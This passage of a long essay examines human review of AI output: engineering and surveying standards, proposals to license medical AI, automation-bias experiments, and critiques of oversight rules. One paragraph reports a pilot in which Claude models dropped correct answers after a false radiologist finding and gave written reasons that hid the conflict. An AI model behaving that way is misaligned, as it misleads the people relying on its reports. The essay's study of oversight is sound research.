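NSPE's Board of Ethical Review considered a case in which one engineer reviewed two AI-assisted documents very differently. Engineer A, an experienced environmental engineer, had to write a report on a groundwater contaminant at a site A had been observing for over a year, and to design changes to the site's groundwater infrastructure. A was a less confident writer, and the mentor who used to review A's drafts had retired. A used AI for both documents, including a newly released drafting tool that A had never used before.

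A gave the AI the client's information, refined the draft report with a few prompts, and checked it thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching online for the report's phrases to make sure the AI had not copied them. But A reviewed the plans only "at a high level" and adjusted some elements to suit the site. The client found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features required by local regulations.

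The board approved of how A had reviewed the report. A was competent to analyze groundwater data, and A's thorough check kept the report under A's direction and control, much as if an intern had written the first draft. The board still found A's conduct partly unethical because A had put the client's private information into an open AI tool without permission and the report lacked the necessary citations.

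With the plans, the board did not object to AI drafting as such, and it did not consider A incompetent. It contrasted A with an engineer in a 1998 case who had offered to design facilities with the help of a CD-ROM, despite having no experience of such work. A had the experience but relied on the plans without a comprehensive check. The board concluded that A had not maintained responsible charge, and that sealing the plans and giving them to the client was therefore unethical. (A had no general duty to tell the client about the AI, although the board recommended that engineers consider doing so when AI plays a significant role.)

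A's license and expertise were the same for both documents. According to NSPE, A's unfamiliarity with the writing software was a reason for the thorough check of the report. A was no more familiar with the drafting tool but checked the plans it produced far less thoroughly. When A signed, A knew whether the report's key facts were right but not whether the plans' dimensions were.

The decision on the report is hard to reconcile with NSPE's own definition of responsible charge, because much of A's work on the text was reviewing it after the AI had written it. The best explanation is probably that A had gathered the information, guided the drafting and knew the site. An engineer who made the same checks on a report about an unfamiliar site might not have satisfied the board.

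The board also took the errors in the plans as a sign that A had not been diligent enough. That is fair, but it shows how much enforcement depends on luck. If the AI had happened to draw sound plans, the client would have had nothing to complain about, even though A's review would have been just as poor.

### Surveyors and doctors

The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), whose members value property and inspect buildings around the world, relies more on written records. Its standard, *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025), has been mandatory since March 9, 2026. It applies when an AI output has a material impact on the service. Examples include a summary that a surveyor relies on in a report, or a recommendation about where in a building to look for a fault.

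The knowledge it requires of each surveyor is modest. Surveyors who use AI need a "basic understanding" of:

- the types of AI system, how they work and how they fail;
- the risk of wrong outputs;
- the risk of bias;
- the risks in how AI systems use data.

A surveyor could probably learn this much in a short course. Learning about the particular product is mainly the firm's job. Before buying it, the firm must ask the supplier in writing about matters such as the accuracy of the training data and any known gaps. The firm must also record as a risk anything the supplier won't disclose.

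The surveyor must use their own judgment to decide whether the output is reliable, and record the decision in writing. The record must state the assumptions, each concern and the reason for it, whether anything could reduce that concern, and whether the output is fit for its intended use. A named, qualified surveyor must prepare or supervise the decision and accept responsibility for using the output. If the output isn't fit for use, the client must receive that conclusion and the reasoning in writing.

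Suppose a program values a house from nearby sales. The surveyor reviewing the estimate might write that there were only three recent sales, that one was between relatives and probably below the market price, and that the estimate is usable with that sale left out. Writing this honestly would be difficult without knowing the local market and looking at the evidence. But a firm could paste the same general warnings about data quality into every file, and that might look like compliance.

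Pullinger and Rowlands make an exception for automated or high-volume work, where surveyors generally don't need to examine every output. The firm must check random samples at regular intervals, and it remains accountable for all the outputs. The standard sets no sample size. If 2 percent of a program's valuations were wrong and the firm checked 50 of them, the sample would have a 36 percent chance of containing no errors.

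The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which represents the boards that license American doctors, issued a policy in April 2024 called *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*. PEGNL lists it among its resources for engineers. Both professions face the same basic problem. If a doctor's only reason for choosing a drug is that a program suggested it, the doctor has not really reviewed the suggestion.

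### Knowledge of the subject, the tool and the job

The engineering and surveying standards ask for three kinds of knowledge, though in very different amounts.

| Body | Subject | Tool | Particular job |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCEES | Stay within one's own competence | Capabilities, limitations and suitable uses | Independent checks, with data sources and assumptions documented |
| North Carolina | Competence from education and experience, gained before using AI on the project | Capabilities and limitations | All data inputs and the project's limits; able to answer questions and reproduce the output |
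| British Columbia | Competence in the area where the AI operates | Enough to identify its risks; for safety-related work, the reasoning behind its output | Documented risk assessment and checks |
| Alberta | Existing professional standards | Risks and limitations | Whether the result is accurate and appropriate |
| Newfoundland | Competence in one's own discipline | Intended use, limitations and performance on problems with known answers | Independent verification of the output |
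| RICS | A qualified surveyor's knowledge, skills and experience | A basic understanding of AI in general | Assumptions and concerns behind each output, except in high-volume work |

Knowledge of the subject is the easiest kind to test, and licensing bodies already test it before they admit anyone. They could also test general knowledge of AI, and the four topics on the RICS list would fit easily into a written exam.

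A working group advised the UK's Engineering Council, which sets the competence standards for British engineers, not to mention AI explicitly in those standards. In the Council's *Close-out Report and Recommendations* (2025), the group argued that any explicit reference would soon be out of date and that other technologies would deserve equal mention. It preferred a general reference to technological change, with AI covered in guidance. That avoids obsolete exam questions, but an engineer could then qualify without showing that they can recognize an AI system's mistakes.

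A practical test would stay useful longer than a list of facts about AI. Newfoundland requires engineers to try a tool on problems with known answers. A licensing body could similarly test engineers by giving them AI-drafted plans with known errors and counting how many they find. None of the standards in the table requires such a test.

Nobody can test a reviewer's knowledge of a particular job in advance, because the reviewer has to learn each project afresh. An auditor could check it afterwards, though, and North Carolina's requirement that engineers be able to answer questions suggests how. The auditor could pick a sealed plan and ask the engineer why a pipe has a certain diameter, or what data the AI used for the water table.

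A conversation may be a better test than a written justification, which an AI can also produce. The Science Council, which registers British scientists, told the Engineering Council working group that it had received two registration applications that were plainly the work of a language model. Most members of the subgroup on registration considered interviews a crucial safeguard, because trained interviewers quickly notice gaps in an applicant's knowledge.

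None of the standards in the table requires the people who sign to pass an exam on AI, or sets a schedule for the regulator to inspect their AI-assisted work. Newfoundland requires firms to audit their own AI systems, and RICS requires them to sample outputs. The regulators mostly get involved after a complaint. In Newfoundland, the complaints committee will then consider what the engineer did to verify the tool and oversee its use, and the engineer can't use the software's mistake as a defense.

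### Licensing AI developers and AI systems

Some proposals would extend licensing beyond the person who signs. In a position statement on AI, NSPE argues that people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems that directly affect public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. Alberta already applies part of this idea to its licensees, who must validate and authenticate any AI products they create in their practice. Licensed developers might give reviewers better information about a tool's weaknesses, but the developers still couldn't know whether the tool was right about a particular site or patient.

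Other proposals would license the AI itself. Most come from medicine, where some systems may soon work without a doctor approving each decision. In Utah, a state pilot program lets a chatbot from Doctronic evaluate patients and recommend renewals of nearly 200 drugs for chronic conditions. The state planned to phase out doctors' review of each case.

Utah's Medical Licensing Board said it learned of the pilot only after the launch, and in late April 2026 it called for an immediate suspension, according to an opinion article in STAT News (2026). The state continued the pilot. In Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026), 11 organizations asked the FSMB that July to press state boards to oppose such systems until further review. In December the FSMB recommended tighter oversight and accountability for AI tools that diagnose conditions or renew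 prescriptions, as Landi (2026) reports in *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI*. State boards decide whether to adopt the recommendations.

A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let AI prescribe drugs without human sign-off. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025) explores licensing as a way to regulate such systems. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, argues for licensing and criticizes Utah's approach. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, but mostly for narrow tasks, and a general-purpose model doesn't fit the device framework well.

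Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, has described how an AI might be licensed to work in a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its doctors. The AI would first have to score at least as well as the median recent candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam, and pass any relevant specialty exams. It would then work in the clinic under supervision, like a doctor in residency, while clinicians reviewed its cases. If it did well enough, it would get a license for a defined range of tasks in that clinic. A digital licensing board would require it to retake updated tests every year and could put it on probation.

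This plan would examine the AI more thoroughly than any standard in the table examines the person who signs off on its work. The plan still depends on human reviewers, because the supervised period is informative only if the clinicians can recognize the AI's mistakes.

A model bill from the Cicero Institute, a policy group started by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, is much friendlier to AI companies. It would license the company as a health care provider and let the company's software diagnose and prescribe without supervision of each case. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) explains that if the state did not decide on an application within 90 days, the company would automatically get a provisional license based on its own sworn statement. Earlier versions of the bill failed in Idaho and Iowa.

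The August version of the Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) would create a board of technologists and clinicians and require a two-thirds vote for any rule restricting what the AI may do. Under the September version, each company would name a doctor as medical director, but that doctor would not automatically be liable for the AI's outputs. This avoids making the doctor a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for failures they had little control over, but it also gives the only licensed person in the arrangement less reason to learn how the system performs.

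The American Medical Association (AMA) uses the word "licensure" for AI too, but only to mean permission for a system to work in a defined clinical capacity. According to Nonalgorithmic, the AMA wants to base liability on each party's authority, access to information and ability to prevent harm. A newer policy, described in the AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, rules out licensing AI as a physician.

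Joshua Sharfstein, a former principal deputy commissioner of the FDA, objects to treating AI agents as clinicians. In a September 2026 article in *JAMA Health Forum*, he argued that an agent is "a technology product sold for profit" and can affect more people's health in one day than any licensed clinician. Nonalgorithmic's *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?* (2026) summarizes his argument.

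The point about scale is stronger, because a faulty agent could make the same mistake with thousands of people before a licensing board had read the first complaint, while a careless doctor harms their own patients. The profit motive is less distinctive, since many doctors and hospitals also work for profit.

Sharfstein would have an independent party check the maker's claims and would look closely at the conditions in which people use the agent. Patients may have good reason to trust an agent that adjusts their blood pressure medication on their own doctor's recommendation, but the same agent may be riskier if anyone can use it without a doctor. The Penn plan partly addresses this concern because it ties the license to one clinic and a defined set of tasks. The Cicero bill does not, because it would stop other licensing boards from restricting reliance on the AI.

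Sharfstein also wants clinicians and their professional organizations to help developers decide which patients an agent should serve and how it should work with doctors. Nonalgorithmic reports his example of a counseling agent, which may do some good for a patient who uses it in moderation but harm one who talks to it for more than 12 hours a day. Passing a medical exam would not show whether the agent could tell those patients apart.

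## How competent reviewers come to approve wrong output

A licensing exam can show that reviewers know the subject, but not how they will respond to a wrong answer already on the screen. Researchers study this by deliberately giving people wrong advice and counting how often they follow it. Most of these experiments come from medicine, and many of the participants were specialists doing tasks similar to their daily work.

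### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

The best-known experiment is *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), which Sánchez (2026) describes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on doctors who use AI. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a breast X-ray looks. Beside each image they saw a suggested category, which they believed came from a new AI product but which the researchers had chosen. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

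| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures allow a rough test of whether a radiologist's approval is evidence that the suggestion was right. When the suggestion was right, a correct rating meant agreeing with it, so the inexperienced radiologists approved about 80 percent of right suggestions. They gave a wrong rating to about 80 percent of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. If they were copying the suggestion each time, they approved right and wrong suggestions equally often, and their agreement carried no information. (This is the worst case, since some may have rejected the suggestion and picked a different wrong category.)

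The very experienced radiologists approved 82 percent of the correct suggestions and at most 55 percent of the wrong ones. Of the 40 suggestions, 70 percent were correct. Among those that a very experienced radiologist approved, at least 78 percent would be correct, so approval was some evidence that a suggestion was correct. But when a suggestion was wrong, these radiologists gave the correct rating less than half the time.

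Real products are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, and no patient's treatment depended on these readings. The experiment also compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done with no suggestion.

Newer work supports the main finding but suggests that experience can protect more than this. In a 2025 study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI had marked an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery, where there was none. Inexperienced readers rated 63 percent of these scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23 percent when they saw its false marks. The share fell from 60 to 47 percent for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63 percent for very experienced ones. Some of the false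 marks were on harmless variations in the shape of an artery, which experienced readers may recognize at once. But each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the result for the very experienced group depends on a few people.

Reviewers also have to notice what the AI has missed. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. In cases where the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 71 percent without the AI and 39 percent with it. The sample was small and the set contained an unusually large number of AI errors, but the readers were professionals, and they missed more cancers with the AI because it had not marked them.

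An older study suggests that better readers are not always safer. Povyakalo and colleagues studied an earlier generation of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) reports that the software raised the cancer detection rate of the least discriminating readers by 1.6 percentage points but lowered that of the six most discriminating by 14.5. A reader who does very well alone has more to lose from following a weaker tool, so experts may resist wrong advice more often than novices and still perform worse than they would have without it.

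### Right judgments that experts gave up

Pathologists often estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are cancerous, because genetic tests need enough tumor DNA to work. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts, more than half with over 15 years of experience, to make this estimate for 20 images. At least two weeks later, the experts estimated the same images again, this time while seeing a working AI system's prediction. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

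The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25 percent, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 assisted assessments, an expert moved their estimate across that threshold to agree with the AI. The change corrected a wrong judgment in 29 of these assessments and replaced a right judgment with a wrong one in the other 38.

Yet the experts' estimates became more accurate on average. Without the countdown, the typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. Both results can be true because an estimate can move closer to the true figure and still end up on the wrong side of the cutoff. Suppose the true figure is 27 percent, and an expert who first said 45 follows the AI and lowers the estimate to 22. The error shrinks from 18 points to 5, but the expert now wrongly concludes that the sample is unsuitable for the test.

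Rosbach and colleagues put the rate of automation bias at 7 percent (38 of 560 judgments). That probably understates the danger of a wrong prediction, because the 560 include cases where the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start. But people who estimate the same image twice rarely give the same number, and without a second unaided round, nobody can tell how many of the 38 judgments would have changed without the AI.

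Experts relied on the AI less if they were more experienced or more confident in their unaided estimates. They gave up a right judgment equally often with and without the countdown (19 times each), but the countdown seems to have made those mistakes larger, with an average error of 28 points instead of 19.

In an earlier study, Wang and colleagues (2023) had 40 clinicians look for torn ligaments in knee scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors the clinicians made with AI assistance, as Bauer (2026) notes in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*. This is a share of errors, while the 7 percent is a share of all assessments. A good AI system prevents many of a clinician's other mistakes, so automation bias can account for a larger share of the errors even as their total number falls.

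Some researchers suspect that experiments exaggerate automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Five of the nine had recruited online workers, who were paid by the task and had no stake in the answers. All four studies that found no bias had experts do tasks that matched their work, and studies that did find bias under those conditions found much less of it. But participants' lack of interest can't fully explain the bias, because the mammography studies also tested specialists on familiar work and found large effects.

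### Explanations, training and language models

Letting reviewers see why a system gave its answer, as Colorado's law is meant to do, may not help them spot wrong answers. Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 457 American hospital clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). The clinicians diagnosed written cases of patients with breathing failure, and got 73 percent right without AI. They then saw predictions from deliberately biased models, such as one that favored pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over, and their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points. When they also saw images highlighting what the model had relied on, their accuracy fell by 9.1 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

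Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite a related finding that explanations written by language models made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though some of the explanations contained errors.

Recent trials have directly tested the effects of wrong advice from language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports one run in Pakistan in summer 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

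Doctors offered error-free ChatGPT recommendations scored 84.9 percent for their diagnostic reasoning, and those offered the flawed set scored 73.3 percent, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Only half of the flawed set contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably closer to 28 points. Some doctors never saw the errors, because only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

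This trial confirms the older experiments' findings for newer technology. KAUST's talk abstract *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026) describes the 14-point drop as relative to doctors without assistance, but according to the trial's own abstract, the comparison group had error-free AI advice. The trial therefore shows that doctors do worse with faulty advice than with sound advice, but not that they would have done better alone. It also does not show that the course was useless, because every participant had taken it.

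Besides the study by Jabbour and colleagues, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation that compared 223 health professionals' accuracy with and without AI advice. Correct advice helped them greatly, while incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were alone.

Outside such tests, doctors may be less inclined to copy AI output. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers compared the notes doctors wrote in real consultations with and without a chatbot's help. An automated classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, which suggests that the doctors were not simply adopting the chatbot's assessments. But the researchers had planted no errors, so the result is little evidence of how many the doctors would have caught.

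### Why reviewers follow wrong output

Attention partly explains why competent reviewers approve wrong output. A mark on a scan draws the eye to one area and away from others, while an unmarked scan gives the reader no particular place to look. In the study of British breast-screening readers, the AI prompts changed where readers looked only when the prompts were wrong.

People can also look carefully at an error without recognizing it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the AI's answers themselves and varied the kind of error. Participants caught 82 percent of typing mistakes, such as swapped digits, and about 77 percent of figures from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught 31 percent of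 the errors that were visible only to someone who understood the rules for what counts.

Participants spent about as long on the wrong suggestions (54 seconds) as on the right ones (55 seconds), so they evidently weren't skipping the hard tables. Many didn't know what would have made the figure wrong, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen, so more attention would not have helped them much.

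Checking also takes effort, and so does disagreeing. Half of the participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to mark it as incorrect. The extra work led the first group to reject fewer wrong suggestions, but also fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy did not suffer, and by a simple comparison was slightly higher, at 68 percent against 66.

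Checking a diagnosis takes more effort than checking a mark on a scan. A radiologist can look again at the marked spot in seconds. Sánchez points out that a doctor checking a language model's diagnosis has to go through much the same reasoning as one starting from nothing. If the doctor had time for that, the advice would save little work. Sánchez suggests this may be why AI has helped more with images than with open-ended diagnosis, though no trial has tested the explanation.

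Fluent writing may make reviewers more likely to approve wrong output. When a person writes a confused paragraph, it's a clue that they may not understand the subject. A language model can write a wrong diagnosis as smoothly as a right one, so the reader loses that clue. NEJM Clinician calls this the "fluency trap". The effect is plausible, but Sánchez found no study that tested whether fluent text increases automation bias.

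The remaining cause is trust, which can be reasonable. Suppose a tool is right 99 times out of 100 and a proper check takes five minutes. A reviewer would spend more than eight hours, on average, to find one error. After several weeks, most people would check less, and on most days nothing would go wrong.

The evidence on how quickly such trust forms is mixed. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that early experience with a system strongly shapes later behavior, and Dratsch and colleagues began their experiment with ten correct suggestions for that reason. Beck and colleagues tested the idea by making the first three suggestions either all right or all wrong, and found no meaningful difference in how people handled the next seven. But three suggestions make a short track record, and no participant in these experiments saw months of correct output.

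Participants' prior attitudes toward AI mattered more. Some had answered questions about AI a week earlier, and those with more favorable views accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate. Skeptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, perhaps because it was only 75 pence.

Some of these causes also apply to advice from humans. In an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, wrong advice worsened doctors' diagnoses about as much whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or a human expert. A second reviewer who sees the first reviewer's verdict is therefore exposed to the same influence.

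AI reviewers can have the same weakness. Roy and colleagues asked four Claude models yes-or-no questions about medical images, then gave them a false finding and asked again. Claude Opus 5 abandoned a right answer in 10 of 13 cases when the false finding was a sentence attributed to a radiologist, but in 1 of 13 when it was attributed to a software tool. This was a small pilot, and the two kinds of finding differed in format as well as supposed source. The models' written reasons almost never mentioned the conflict and often cited the image as support for the wrong answer.

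### When a biased reviewer is still an improvement

People who sometimes follow bad advice may still do better with AI than without it, because most of the advice is good. The largest trial that Sánchez reviews, MASAI, randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women in Sweden's breast-screening program to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The radiologists were presumably as prone to automation bias as anyone else, but AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual reading. It also reduced the reading workload by 44 percent and did not wrongly flag a larger share of healthy women.

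In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. The experiment did not measure how they would do alone, so suppose, as an invented figure, that they would rate 70 percent correctly. If *e* is the share of wrong suggestions, their overall accuracy with AI is 79.7 − 59.9*e* percent, which is above 70 percent as long as the AI is wrong less than about 16 percent of the time. They would therefore do better without the AI at the experiment's error rate of 30 percent, but at an error rate of 5 percent the AI would raise their accuracy to about 77 percent.

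But that gain comes from the AI, not the review. In the same example, the suggestions alone would be right 95 percent of the time. The radiologist lowers this to 77 percent by overruling a fifth of the right suggestions and correcting only a fifth of the wrong ones. A hospital that compared the radiologist's work before and after buying the AI would see an improvement, even though the review was making the AI's output less accurate.

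*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which fifty doctors worked through difficult written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent, not clearly different from the 74 percent scored by those with only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The trial did not measure why doctors with GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-4 alone, but they may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or asked poor questions.

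Later work is more favorable to assisted doctors. Bokov and colleagues cite a 2025 trial in which GPT-4 improved doctors' treatment decisions, though the doctors took longer. In a 2026 trial they cite, AI improved diagnosis whether doctors consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. They also cite 2026 reviews in which assisted clinicians did better on average than unassisted ones, though results varied widely between studies and there was a substantial risk that unfavorable results went unpublished. The assisted doctors did not necessarily outperform the AI alone.

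KAUST reports a 27.5-point gain and attributes it to a course in AI literacy. The trial appears to be *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, in which all 60 doctors took the course before the researchers divided them into groups. If so, the gain probably reflects access to the model, and the trial can't show what the course contributed.

For a hospital deciding whether to buy a tool, the average result may matter most. A law that requires sign-off usually has the narrower purpose of stopping wrong outputs. The average can be high even when reviewers catch only a small share of the errors, because a good system makes so few that missing most of them barely lowers it.

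### Ben Green's argument against oversight rules

The policy scholar Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such laws can do harm. Green surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms in government. The argument has four main steps:

1. Governments permit the use of risky algorithms on the understanding that a person will oversee them.
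2. This protects the public only if that person can tell when the algorithm is wrong and override it in those cases.
3. People generally can't do this reliably.
4. The rule therefore offers little protection, but it makes the algorithm seem safe and lets agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the person overseeing it.

Green concludes that oversight rules legitimize systems that nobody has shown to be acceptable. Green argues that an agency should instead have to justify using an algorithm at all and present evidence that its form of oversight works. The public and its representatives would then decide whether to allow the algorithm.

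The claim that permission depends on oversight fits the GDPR well, because the limits on automated decisions no longer apply once a person is really involved. It fits the EU's AI Act less well, because the Act has separate requirements for matters such as accuracy and data quality. A provider would still have to meet those even if human oversight failed completely.

Catching the algorithm's errors may not be the only way a reviewer protects people. In Colorado's example of the tenant with proof that investigations had cleared them, the reviewer corrects the decision by considering evidence the software never had. This takes a willingness to look at the file, but no particular skill at detecting software faults. Green's argument counts less against review on request, where the person affected points out what is wrong, than against routine approval, where nobody does.

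The evidence for the third step has grown since 2022, but "can't" is too strong as a general claim. False aneurysm marks did not sway very experienced readers, and even in the mammography experiment they corrected nearly half of the wrong suggestions. Performance also depends on the conditions of review. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 doctors, warning cues raised scores by 7.6 points. But Green's argument requires only the weaker premise that lawmakers can't assume a qualified person will catch errors, and the experiments support that well.

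Bauer adds that nobody can observe this ability directly. A regulator can see from records that a company assigned someone to oversight and trained them, but those records are poor evidence of whether that person would notice a wrong output.

Some faults are also invisible to anyone who reviews one case at a time. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program from the company Epic that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Independent researchers examined 38,455 hospital stays and found that the program missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 percent of its alerts were false. Doctors had seen the alerts one patient at a time and could not have learned those rates from any single alert.

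Obermeyer and colleagues studied a program that used past spending as a measure of illness when selecting patients for extra care. Because less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the program selected too few Black patients. When the researchers simulated selection with a direct measure of illness, the share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. A doctor who checked each selected patient's file might have agreed with every choice and missed the fault, because the patients wrongly left out were not on the list.

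Green's last step is a claim about politics, which laboratory experiments can't test. It fits two court cases in which Cigna and South Wales Police defended their systems by pointing to the people involved. But judges rejected both arguments, so having a human in the process does not always make a system look legitimate.

Defenders of oversight rules can also ask what would replace them. A government that gave up on human review might let the software decide alone, as the UK now allows for most significant decisions. Green's proposal is meant to prevent this by making agencies prove their case first. It would also answer the point about average results, since an agency could argue openly that a system is accurate enough to use even though its reviewers catch few errors. The agency would then have to defend the system's accuracy rather than rely on the reviewer's presence.

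The proof Green asks for is much easier to provide in some fields than in others. A screening program eventually learns about many of the cancers it missed, because patients return with symptoms. An agency that refuses someone a benefit may never find out that the refusal was wrong, particularly if the person doesn't appeal.

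## Deciding what a particular reviewer has to know

The experiments on automation bias measured groups of people, and a group average can't tell a hospital or an engineering firm whether one particular person should sign. That depends on the person, the tool and the kind of output together. One way to decide is to work backwards from the possible errors:

1. List the ways in which this kind of output could be wrong.
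2. For each error, write down what someone would have to know to notice it.
3. Find out whether the proposed reviewer knows it.
4. If they don't, teach them, give them the missing information, or have someone else review that part.

The second step usually produces a list of four things the reviewer must know: the subject, the tool's typical failures on this task, facts about the case that did not come from the tool, and the limits of the reviewer's own competence.

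### Testing for the four kinds of knowledge

If a university uses AI to grade exams and a lecturer has to approve the grades, the lecturer must know the subject well enough to recognize a wrong grade, including when a student reaches the right answer by a method the marking scheme doesn't cover. A degree is only indirect evidence of this. The university could instead test the lecturer on a batch of graded answers, including some it knows are misgraded, and count how many wrong grades the lecturer catches and how many correct ones they reject.

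Knowing the tool means knowing where it is likely to make mistakes. If a lecturer knows that this AI tends to give too many points to long answers full of the right terms, they can read the long answers first. A general warning that AI makes mistakes doesn't help them choose which answers to check. The European Data Protection Supervisor's report on human oversight, *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), recommends that training include a sample of cases in which the system was wrong, because direct exposure to failures can reduce automation bias. The university could test this knowledge by showing the lecturer some ungraded answers and asking which ones the AI is likely to misgrade. A lecturer who can't do better than chance doesn't know the tool's failures, even after training.

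The facts of the case include what the student wrote, and perhaps that someone corrected a misprint in question 3 during the exam. If the lecturer sees only the AI's summary of each answer, they can check that the grade fits the summary, but they can't tell whether the summary is accurate. A simple test is to cover the AI's output and ask the lecturer which facts bear on the grade and where each one came from. If they all came from the AI, the lecturer has checked only that the AI's output is consistent with itself.

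The lecturer needs to know their own limits, for example when an answer depends on a statistical method they have never used. This is the hardest kind of knowledge to test, because someone who doesn't understand a method may not notice that they don't. The university could ask the lecturer how sure they are of each judgment, then check how often they were right. Judgments they were 90 percent sure of should be right about nine times in ten.

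Reviewers make errors when they overestimate or underestimate their own competence. *Knowing about knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) found that people who overestimated their own performance relied too little on AI advice, which would lead a reviewer to reject correct outputs. The EDPS describes the opposite problem, in which operators let a system's errors pass because they feel unqualified to challenge its work on specialized data.

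### The other conditions for effective oversight

A reviewer can know all this and still be ineffective. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person oversees a system effectively only if they meet four conditions, which are together sufficient:

- *Causal power*: they can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- *Epistemic access*: they know enough about the situation, including what the risks are and which action would avert them.
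- *Self-control*: they can decide on an action and carry it out, which someone exhausted or unable to concentrate may not manage.
- *Fitting intentions*: they want to reduce the risks, while giving due weight to other people's interests.

The four kinds of knowledge are mostly what epistemic access means for a reviewer. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge is sufficient, because it varies with the setting. They also don't make competence a separate condition, because they think a competent person is more likely to meet the other conditions. Knowing one's limits also helps with self-control, because a reviewer who notices their attention slipping can stop.

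In Australia's Robodebt scheme, reviewers failed for reasons other than ignorance. Between 2016 and 2019, software compared welfare recipients' tax records with the income they had reported and produced debt notices where the two differed. According to EDPS, staff in theory had the power and understanding to override the software, but their performance targets rewarded the number of notices, not their accuracy. In Poland, the public employment service used an algorithm to decide how much support each job seeker would get. Advisors could formally override the result, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this. Knowing more about the job seeker would not have helped an advisor whose manager prohibited overrides.

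Having no power may also affect how much people feel they know. In an experiment on overseeing a drone, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker link between themselves and the drone's crash. This doesn't show that they actually knew less, but a reviewer who expects to be ignored has little reason to study the file.

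Sterz and colleagues also hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make someone morally responsible. This explains why it seems unfair to blame a doctor for missing something in a file the doctor could not open. It works less well for a doctor who could have opened the file but didn't bother, because that doctor also lacks the knowledge and so would not be responsible under the definition. One could reply that being able to get the facts is enough for responsibility, but effective review also requires someone to have read the file.

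### Whether the reviewer must be able to do the task unaided

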